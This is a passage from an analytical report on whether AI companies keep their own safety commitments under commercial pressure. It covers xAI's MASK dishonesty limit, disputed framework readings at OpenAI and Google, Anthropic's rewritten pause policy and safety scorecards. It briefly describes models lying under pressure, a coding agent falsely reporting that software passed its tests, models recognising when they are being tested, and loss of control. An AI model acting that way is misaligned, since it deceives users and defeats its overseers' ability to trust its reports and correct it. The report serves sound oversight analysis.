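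However, a chipmaker has particular reasons to check its work, because it cannot change a chip that has left the factory and buyers return faulty ones. Intel took a charge of $475 million in 1994, mostly to replace Pentium processors that got some divisions wrong. The severe risks in a safety framework mostly threaten people who are not customers, so critics can accept that customers pay for reliability and still maintain that they don't pay for protection against these risks. A software firm that buys a coding model gains very little when the model refuses to help a stranger with a pathogen, and it loses something each time an overcautious filter blocks harmless work. Some customers, like the rule-breakers in Anthropic's revenue estimate, may be paying for the harmful use itself.

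Huang's figures support the critics' argument. He told Klein that most AI companies today put 80% of their effort into capability, roughly the reverse of Nvidia's split. He expects the balance to flip and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. That may happen, but if customers already paid for that much testing, companies competing hard for them would presumably be doing more of it.

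Reputation is also a flawed reward, because it can keep one careful company in business but will not make a whole industry careful. If customers pay extra for whichever company is more careful than its rival, the extra money helps a company that waits while the other ships. If both wait, neither is more careful, so neither gets the extra money and each is again 4 better off shipping.

### Whether anyone is pushing

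Huang rejected the second premise when Klein put it to him, saying that no one is pushing the companies to ship untested products. He said they should not ship a product that is not ready, and that if they really have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He added that he had not heard before that company heads wanted antitrust or product liability rules relaxed so that they could slow down.

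*Pacing the Frontier* disagrees with him, saying that each company, and each country, is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Pachocki. These people make the decisions, so their account should count for more than a supplier's impression. But they also have an interest in calling the race unavoidable, because that excuses their own part in it. Nvidia has an interest too, since it sells chips to most of the companies in the race and would lose sales if they slowed down.

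According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic need steadily better models to justify their valuations and to stop customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and can be cheaper to run. Both pressures are plausible, but they need not determine every decision. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September, as Couldry acknowledges in Jacobin, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run.

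According to the second premise, a company that delays alone will lose customers, staff or investors, but there is little direct evidence of such losses. A few employees' accounts of how the pressure feels cannot establish how large the losses would be, and companies may overestimate them. The argument may hold even if they do, since companies act on the losses they expect.

### The careful company at the front

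Amodei answers the second premise differently, arguing that a careful company can survive at the frontier and change how the others behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic sought "a middle way" between leaving the technology alone and building it recklessly. By showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, it would lead companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that it matters who is at the front, because whether a model helps with a cyberattack or escapes control depends on how its developers train, test and guard it.

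In the example, a careful leader would have to change the figures for everyone, perhaps by inventing cheaper tests that rivals can copy or by teaching customers to ask for them. Something like this happened with safety frameworks, when Anthropic published an early one in September 2023 and other developers followed. But companies can just as easily copy a rival that weakens its commitments, and Anthropic is among those that have since weakened or dropped their pause pledges.

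Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race. When he wrote in September, it was beating OpenAI, preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine, and he would certainly not leave the job to the company in the lead.

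This reply is stronger than a charge of hypocrisy. A careful company needs the best models if it is to have influence, so it has to keep building better ones, and each new model gives its rivals a reason to hurry. It is hard to say whether Anthropic has done more to spread caution or to speed up the race, because nobody can observe the industry without it. Amodei himself has made a considerable concession to the critics, as he no longer thinks that careful building is enough. In September he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can catch up.

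### Liability as an outside check

The threat of lawsuits makes the third premise look false. Huang told Klein that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, and Mills reports that President Trump and others make the same point. After a broken promise, staff who joined for the mission may also leave, and investors who relied on a safety claim when they bought shares may sue if it was misleading. L should include all of these consequences, which can follow even where no regulator exists.

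Critics answer that L is too small. To recover damages, a victim usually has to show that a particular model caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal used several tools. Courts take years, while a rival's launch may be a week away. The worst harms also exceed what any company can pay. A company worth $1.5 trillion could not compensate the victims of a severe pandemic, and since its shareholders cannot lose more than they own, they have too little reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Gallagher notes that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount that Anthropic took in roughly every sixteen minutes in the first half of 2026.

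Aircraft makers have faced liability for much longer than AI companies. *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes how Boeing withheld information from regulators about a flaw in an automated flight system before two of its planes crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing's passengers cared a great deal about safety, and the company had every reason to expect lawsuits. In July 2024 it agreed to plead guilty to fraud, but a judge rejected the agreement, and in 2025 prosecutors accepted a deal without a conviction.

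One scandal, chosen because it ended badly, can't show how often companies put profit ahead of safety. Large airliners are very safe, and a defender of liability could argue that this is partly because manufacturers have to pay for crashes. But aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft type without waiting for a court, as they did with Boeing's, and the critics want something closer to that power over AI companies.

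### Less careful rivals, and China

Some opponents accept all the critics' premises but object to their proposals. They argue that if a careful company slows down, a careless one will take its customers, and that Chinese companies may catch up if American ones slow down together. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post that Mills quotes. Amodei argues that not building the technology may simply hand it to authoritarian powers.

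The objection offers a justification for letting promises yield to competition, but it does not rebut the charge that they do. It also applies the second premise to countries as well as companies. In the example, an American penalty above 4 would lead A and B to wait, while a foreign company C, which faces no penalty, could ship. The two 10s would then shrink, perhaps by a lot. A government can ban C's model at home, but it cannot keep C out of every other market or stop C's own government from using the model.

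One answer from critics is for companies to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for doing so. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, commented that no one is willing to stop unilaterally and that surviving the race requires coordination. The proposal is sensible, but an agreement needs a way for each side to check on the other, and *Pacing the Frontier* says that the tools are missing.

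Delay also does not always help a rival. A company that spends three months protecting its model weights against theft may keep a lead that a single theft could have erased. If the danger is that a model escapes human control, it matters much less which country built it. The argument that delay helps China is strongest when the risk is military or political domination by another state and the foreign developer is close behind. It does little to justify skipping a two-week test to launch before a domestic competitor.

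Chinese developers can make the same argument about their foreign rivals. If both sides find it convincing, neither will ever slow down, however bad the test results are. Anyone who relies on the argument ought to say how large a lead they would need before giving up some of it for safety.

### Bad faith or pressure

A company acts in bad faith if it never meant to keep its promise or conceals that it has stopped trying, whereas a company that gives way to commercial pressure may have been sincere when it made the promise. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because replacing the chief executive could end bad faith but would leave the successor under the same pressure. Some critics don't care about the difference, since the public ends up with the same untested model either way.

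Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn their products could wipe out humanity, they are advertising their own importance and asking for unprecedented investment, while drawing attention away from the damage AI already does. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that many of the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and in some cases before the industry existed. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half of them put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more.

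Alexander has the stronger argument about whether the fear is sincere. But even if the leaders of A and B were both terrified of what they are building, on these figures they would still have an incentive to ship. A leader can believe a warning while also noticing that it helps with fundraising.

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence. They could show that executives were already planning exceptions when they signed a commitment, which would be bad faith, or that they argued over the decision and someone brought up a rival's launch date, which would suggest pressure. Kokotajlo, who still gives talks to employees of the AI companies, described to Mills a "continuous process of conflicted feelings", with staff asking whether they should stop. This fits pressure better than bad faith, although the people with doubts may not be the ones who decide.

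Outsiders seldom see such documents, but they can watch how a company treats rules that would also bind its rivals. In the example, a binding rule raises each company's earnings from 7 to 10, so a company under real pressure should want one. A company acting in bad faith would praise regulation in speeches but lobby against the details. Public support alone proves little, partly because strict rules can shut out smaller competitors. It would be stronger evidence if a company accepted an inspector it had not chosen and who could stop its next release.

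The timing and direction of rule changes help show whether companies are correcting rules they wrote too early or responding to commercial pressure. A company that is learning should tighten some rules and loosen others, and it should do so after new findings about risk. Learning is a poor explanation if the company loosens only the rules that cost it money, shortly before its own launches or just after a competitor's.

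### What would refute the argument

The argument can easily become impossible to refute. Whenever a company keeps a promise, a critic can say that keeping it must have cost little, which makes the claim that companies break costly promises true by definition. To prevent this, someone has to estimate the cost before the company decides whether to keep the promise, for instance from the company's expected sales and the date of a rival's launch.

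A clear counterexample would be a company that held back a finished, saleable model for months because its own published rule required it, while a rival sold a comparable model and no law demanded the delay. That company would have accepted 4 when it could have had 7. One such case would refute the claim that commercial pressure always overrides safety promises when they become expensive. Most critics need only the weaker claim that it usually does, and refuting that would take several cases at more than one company. The critics' argument would also be weaker if companies that delayed alone kept their customers and investors, because the second premise would then be wrong even if the leaders had believed it.

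Effective enforcement would test whether safety promises fail because of competition, as Hermle and Leicht argue, or because of the pursuit of profit itself, as Couldry argues. If governments made every developer likely to face a large penalty for noncompliance, and companies began to keep their promises, Hermle and Leicht would have been right about the cause. If companies kept looking for ways around the rules even though obeying them put no company at a competitive disadvantage, competition would no longer explain it, and Couldry's argument would look much stronger.

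## When a company has broken, stretched or rewritten its own rule

Until enforcement is strong enough to run that test, the best evidence is how companies have behaved under rules they wrote themselves. Take the invented rule about practice networks again: if a model breaks into three or more of ten, the company holds it back until its filters work. A company can open a gap between such a rule and its conduct in four ways:

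- It breaches the rule, by releasing a model that broke into five networks while the filters still fail.
- It adopts a convenient reading of a vague phrase, for instance by deciding that a model which got one hint from a tester was not "working alone", so its break-ins do not count.
- It rewrites the rule before it binds, by raising the threshold from three networks to six shortly before a new model takes the test.
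- It publishes late or not at all, so that outsiders learn the score only after customers have used the model for weeks.

Outsiders can prove that a company broke its rule by comparing what it did with what the rule required. A dispute over the rule's meaning is harder to judge, because the company may sincerely have meant what it now claims. Rewriting a rule may not break any promise. Late publication makes all of these harder to detect.

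Much of the public record comes from the Watchtower dashboard of Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, which logs apparent violations of companies' safety policies as well as changes to them. Because the dashboard lists only problems, and not the releases for which a company followed its framework, it can show that problems exist but not how common they are.

### xAI's limit on lying

The clearest breach is xAI's. Its Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025), published on 20 August 2025, made deployment conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave the rate for a new coding model as 71.9%.

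MASK is a public test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers first ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes. Suppose it consistently answers that a drug has left the market. The testers then tell it to act as the manufacturer's press officer, and a journalist asks whether patients can still buy the drug. Answering yes counts as a lie, but sidestepping the question does not. A model that repeats a mistaken belief about the drug also counts as honest. xAI's rate is the share of questions on which the model held a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it.

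The questions push a model to lie, so the 71.9% figure does not mean that Grok Code Fast 1 lies that often in ordinary answers. This also makes a limit of one half less absurd than it sounds, although a model could lie on 49 of every 100 questions and stay within it.

xAI gave its reason for releasing the model in the card. It had built the model for coding and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". But the limit applied to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models. xAI had also noted earlier in the same card that customers could use the model for general chat, and had given this as its reason for running the test at all.

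Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. An agent that edits files and runs programs also reports on its own work. If it wrongly reports that the software passed its tests, the user may install it without checking further.

xAI had a better defence available. Near the end of the framework, it allowed that for some types of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might give to trusted defenders. But xAI did not invoke this clause in the card, or weigh any benefits against the result, or mention the limit. If the clause covers a case like this one, then every limit in the framework was only advice, and xAI had promised much less than it appeared to.

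It is less clear that commercial pressure caused the breach. xAI must have been close to releasing the model when it published the limit, and could easily have restricted the limit to general-purpose assistants. Carelessness explains its failure to do so at least as well as greed does. The breach also may not have put anyone in danger. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger that a model with goals of its own does enormous harm.

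Later results show that whether a model meets the limit can depend on how it is tested. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 0.47 when the model reasons before answering and 0.63 when it does not. The model therefore meets the limit only when it reasons first, and xAI had not specified which setting counts. According to Gallagher, Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. For its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI used a modified version of MASK. The new version may be better, but a limit of one half on the original test does not automatically carry over to it.

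### Disputed readings at OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this rating should have triggered misalignment safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These safeguards protect against a model that works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

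OpenAI said in its defence that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task for a long time without supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy. A model that loses track of its task after an hour has less chance to carry out a plan of its own than one that can work alone for a week. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Its reading makes the safeguards depend on a condition it cannot reliably test for, and OpenAI treats that condition as unmet in the meantime. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. If Anthropic could not show that a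 model was safely below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

OpenAI disclosed the mismatch, though far into the document. It could have avoided the dispute by correcting the framework before releasing the model, or by applying the safeguards while it argued about their purpose.

Google's 12 February release of an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, is disputed. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

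When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the company added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that the update had passed them. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro, and that people had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

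The inference is plausible, though Google has not confirmed it in the replies that Gallagher reports. Google's first answer missed the point. A company can make the same model much more capable by giving it longer to reason, so an old model can still show a material increase in performance, and a 2.7-fold rise in score seems material. Google could have argued that a puzzle test is a poor measure of biological or cyber risks, which would at least have addressed its own wording.

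Google's second answer is stronger. In the words Gallagher quotes, Google promised to carry out evaluations. If it did so before the launch, it kept that promise and failed only to publish the results in time. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because they have only the spokesperson's word. In both disputes the company's reading prevailed by default, because no independent body could rule on the question before the model was released.

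### Reports that come late

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report on every significant new model. It had made similar promises in Seoul and under a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not published a card. It also did not answer when they asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing.

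Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. It had labelled the first release experimental, which might excuse a short delay if only a few testers had access, but it had offered the model to the public. Google could say it had kept its word because none of the promises set a deadline for the report, but the same argument would allow a report a year later, when the model was obsolete and nobody needed the information.

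Google's practice since then has been uneven. It published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro at launch, but published no new evaluations for the Deep Think update a week earlier. Other companies have also published late. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card. xAI (2025) issued a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months, but took more than six.

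In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the required three-month interval ended, a trivial delay. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic also disclosed a more important problem in that review, which is still on its website. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. A weak test can place a model below a threshold that it would otherwise have crossed. Anthropic judged this risk to be low, and outsiders know about the shortfall only because the company reported it.

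### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matters more than any of these cases, because other developers adopted its idea of a safety framework and governments then drew on those frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. From September 2023, the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

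In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. It tested models against thresholds, one of which was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If these were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking certain answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it could not protect them from theft. The rule for a model still in training was equally definite: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

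The one exception was in a footnote, where Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter safeguards are mostly among the recommendations, and of these it writes: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both concerning models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one:

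- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

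| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The required safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or pause training | Delay only in the two situations above |
| A competitor goes ahead without comparable safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements, if it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation | No promise to delay |
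| A model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Protect the weights against theft by states, at a minimum | Pursue ambitious security research and monitor internal work closely; protection against the strongest attackers becomes a recommendation for the industry |

The promises leave out the case that worries the critics most, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In the two-company example, Anthropic now promises to wait if it knows that B is waiting, but makes no promise if B ships.

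The rewrite also changes what happens when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed grounds for believing that a competitor was behaving dangerously before it could relax its own rules, so the pause stayed in force when it was in doubt. The new policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, or clear evidence that they are far behind. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and in those cases it no longer promises to pause.

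### Anthropic's reasons

In the new policy, Anthropic calls its difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

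This reason does not explain the whole change. Under the footnote in the old policy, Anthropic could already have lowered its own requirements and said so if a competitor had gone ahead without safeguards. It did not have to give up the pause in every other situation.

Holden Karnofsky gives a different and better reason. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he said the original policy had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the capabilities in question. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it would have to slow down, at ruinous commercial cost, while its competitors kept building. The people interpreting the test knew this. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he says the pressure was real.

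A promise of this sort can therefore damage the evidence it depends on. A company can report a positive result frankly if the result has no consequences for it, but if the result would stop its next product, every doubtful point in the analysis becomes an opportunity to conclude that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic's tests had many doubtful points by the time of the rewrite. Two weeks earlier, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

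Crossing this threshold would probably not have forced Anthropic to pause, though the timing of the rewrite looks suspicious. Under the old policy, a model that crossed it needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had put in place in 2025, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The costly requirement, security against theft by states, applied only at the next threshold, which Anthropic was apparently not about to cross when it rewrote the rule.

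An earlier and much smaller change fits the suspicion better. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against insiders who had standing access to the systems that handle model weights, or who could request it. The company explained that the main danger was many people getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not significantly affect that danger. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

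### A thinner document for the law

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill. It could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained the pause commitment when the law was about to take effect. Instead it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as significantly thinner. This framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, outside the document with legal force. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic confirms this division, calling the policy "our voluntary framework" and leaving statutory duties to separate documents.

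One innocent explanation is that lawyers do not like to turn an ambitious goal into a legal duty, because a client that narrowly misses it may be fined when a less ambitious competitor is not. Anthropic also points out that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that need not match the definition in a statute. Still, a company that expects to keep a promise has less reason to leave it out of the enforceable document. Leaving promises out also makes compliance a poor measure of safety. Gallagher expects that an audit would probably find that Anthropic followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

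### Whether an honest revision is better than an unkept promise

Anthropic announced its rewrite, kept the earlier versions on its website and identified the abandoned commitment in the introduction. It handled this better than xAI, which never mentioned the limit it had exceeded. A company that will not pause alone should not let governments and the public plan as if it will. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, dropping the promise may also have made Anthropic's test results more believable.

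Critics answer that a pause commitment has value only if it holds when it becomes inconvenient. For more than two years the commitment helped Anthropic recruit staff, reassure officials and argue that companies could be trusted to write their own rules. If Anthropic could withdraw it once the drawbacks became clear, staff and officials never had the protection they thought they were getting. Gallagher thinks the requirements failed because they applied only to Anthropic, not because the requirements themselves were wrong.

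Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which it could not revise by itself. They rule out any model whose severe risks a signatory cannot keep below its thresholds, with no exception for competition. Anthropic had written in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped to satisfy these commitments. A policy that lets Anthropic go ahead because others are going ahead is much harder to reconcile with them. Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds and may take competitors' models into account, but if a threshold rises whenever a competitor is reckless, it puts no upper limit on the risk.

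On balance, Anthropic was right to correct a promise it no longer meant to keep, but it gave up more than its reasons required. It could have kept the pause as the default and made exceptions only after publishing evidence that a particular competitor had gone ahead unsafely. Relieving the pressure on its testers would still have required someone outside Anthropic to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

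### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in situations the policy does not cover. In the appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now writes that "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Because this wording describes an attitude, no outsider could show that the company had failed to honour it.

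Anthropic's other changes both tightened and loosened its rules. Later in April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, the company stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see them in full, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

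Anthropic also adjusted the threshold at which AI counts as having dramatically accelerated AI research. The July version clarifies that a model does not cross it merely because progress is much faster than it would be without AI. If overall progress is steady or slowing because other sources of progress are running out, that speedup alone does not meet the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend does not indicate. The reasoning is sound, but the change also means that the remaining promises to delay apply in fewer circumstances.

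Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a roadmap of safety targets, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has so far followed through on at least part of this. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic made that judgement itself, however, and a company can be candid about goals it expects to reach. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weaknesses in the company's own argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

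EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a planned policy framework on how fast AI development should go. Meanwhile, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In an essay published the same day, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not name a test result that would change his mind.

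### The same exit at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their restraint depend on their competitors before Anthropic did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

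The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who put Meta in the same group, called the changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of them share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk, so they may be readier to see the changes as a retreat. But the texts of Anthropic's two policies support their criticism of Anthropic.

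Several competitors adopted similar exceptions, which supports Hermle and Leicht's explanation over one based on the character of any single company's leaders. The companies could also have all noticed the same flaw in their first drafts, since a pause by one company achieves less when others carry on. The two explanations overlap, because the flaw is that competition puts a company that keeps the promise at a disadvantage.

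The exceptions are riskier together than separately. If several companies may relax their rules once a competitor has relaxed its own, the least careful developer can free the others to relax theirs. Each company that lowers its safeguards in response gives the next a reason to follow, and can truthfully say that somebody else moved first. OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement would at least let outsiders see this happening, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor's safeguards were worse, probably without having seen them.

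## What safety scorecards measure and what they found

Outsiders rarely get to see AI companies' safeguards, so several groups have compared them by scoring the companies' documents. These scorecards cover many companies and record good practice as well as bad, so they can show what is typical, unlike a list of broken rules.

### From documents to grades

Scorecard makers break a broad idea, such as good risk management, into narrower questions called indicators or criteria. They collect the companies' documents, score each company on each question and combine the scores.

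A grader might assess the invented rule about practice networks by asking whether the company's framework contains a numerical threshold, whether outsiders test the safeguards, and whether the company promises to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The rule would earn full marks on all three. The score would be the same a day after the company released a model that had broken into five networks, unless the grader also asked about conduct and someone had found out what the company had done.

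Graders also have to decide how to score missing information. If a company publishes nothing about how it protects its model weights, they can give it zero, leave the question out or ask the company. Most of the graders discussed here treat missing information as a failure. That rewards openness, but a company with good safeguards it doesn't disclose can look the same as a careless one.

### Nine companies before a panel

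The AI Safety Index covers the widest range of subjects. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety domain covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and might escape control. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and surveyed all nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, with each reviewer grading the domains closest to their expertise.

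The reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Future of Life Institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to zero for an F, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight. The table shows the results alongside those of two earlier editions, published in July and December 2025.

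| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
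| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades make some changes look bigger than they are. OpenAI went from a C+ in winter to a C in summer because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer giving OpenAI a C instead of a B in a single domain would lower that domain's average by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a change this small reflects more than one person's opinion.

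xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss. The company had answered the winter survey but ignored this one. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether its models can do AI research. They also cited reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within a year, although the company had no published safety framework at any point. Some of that swing probably comes from changes to the scorecard. The winter edition had 35 indicators and eight reviewers, according to the Future of Life Institute. By summer, two reviewers had left and a new one had joined, and the Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

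Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B- in July 2026, although the company had given up its pause commitment in between. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also praised the framework's detail and its provision for outside review, which apparently mattered more to some of them. A single grade combines how thorough a framework is with how firmly it binds the company, and Anthropic's had become more thorough but less binding.

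Existential safety was the weakest domain. The best grade in the summer edition's table was a D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, although the text says only that no company exceeds a C-. Google DeepMind got a D and the other six failed. (The text also gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C+ at one point, but its score of 2.28 corresponds to the C in the table.) Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems and ranked them above the rest mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

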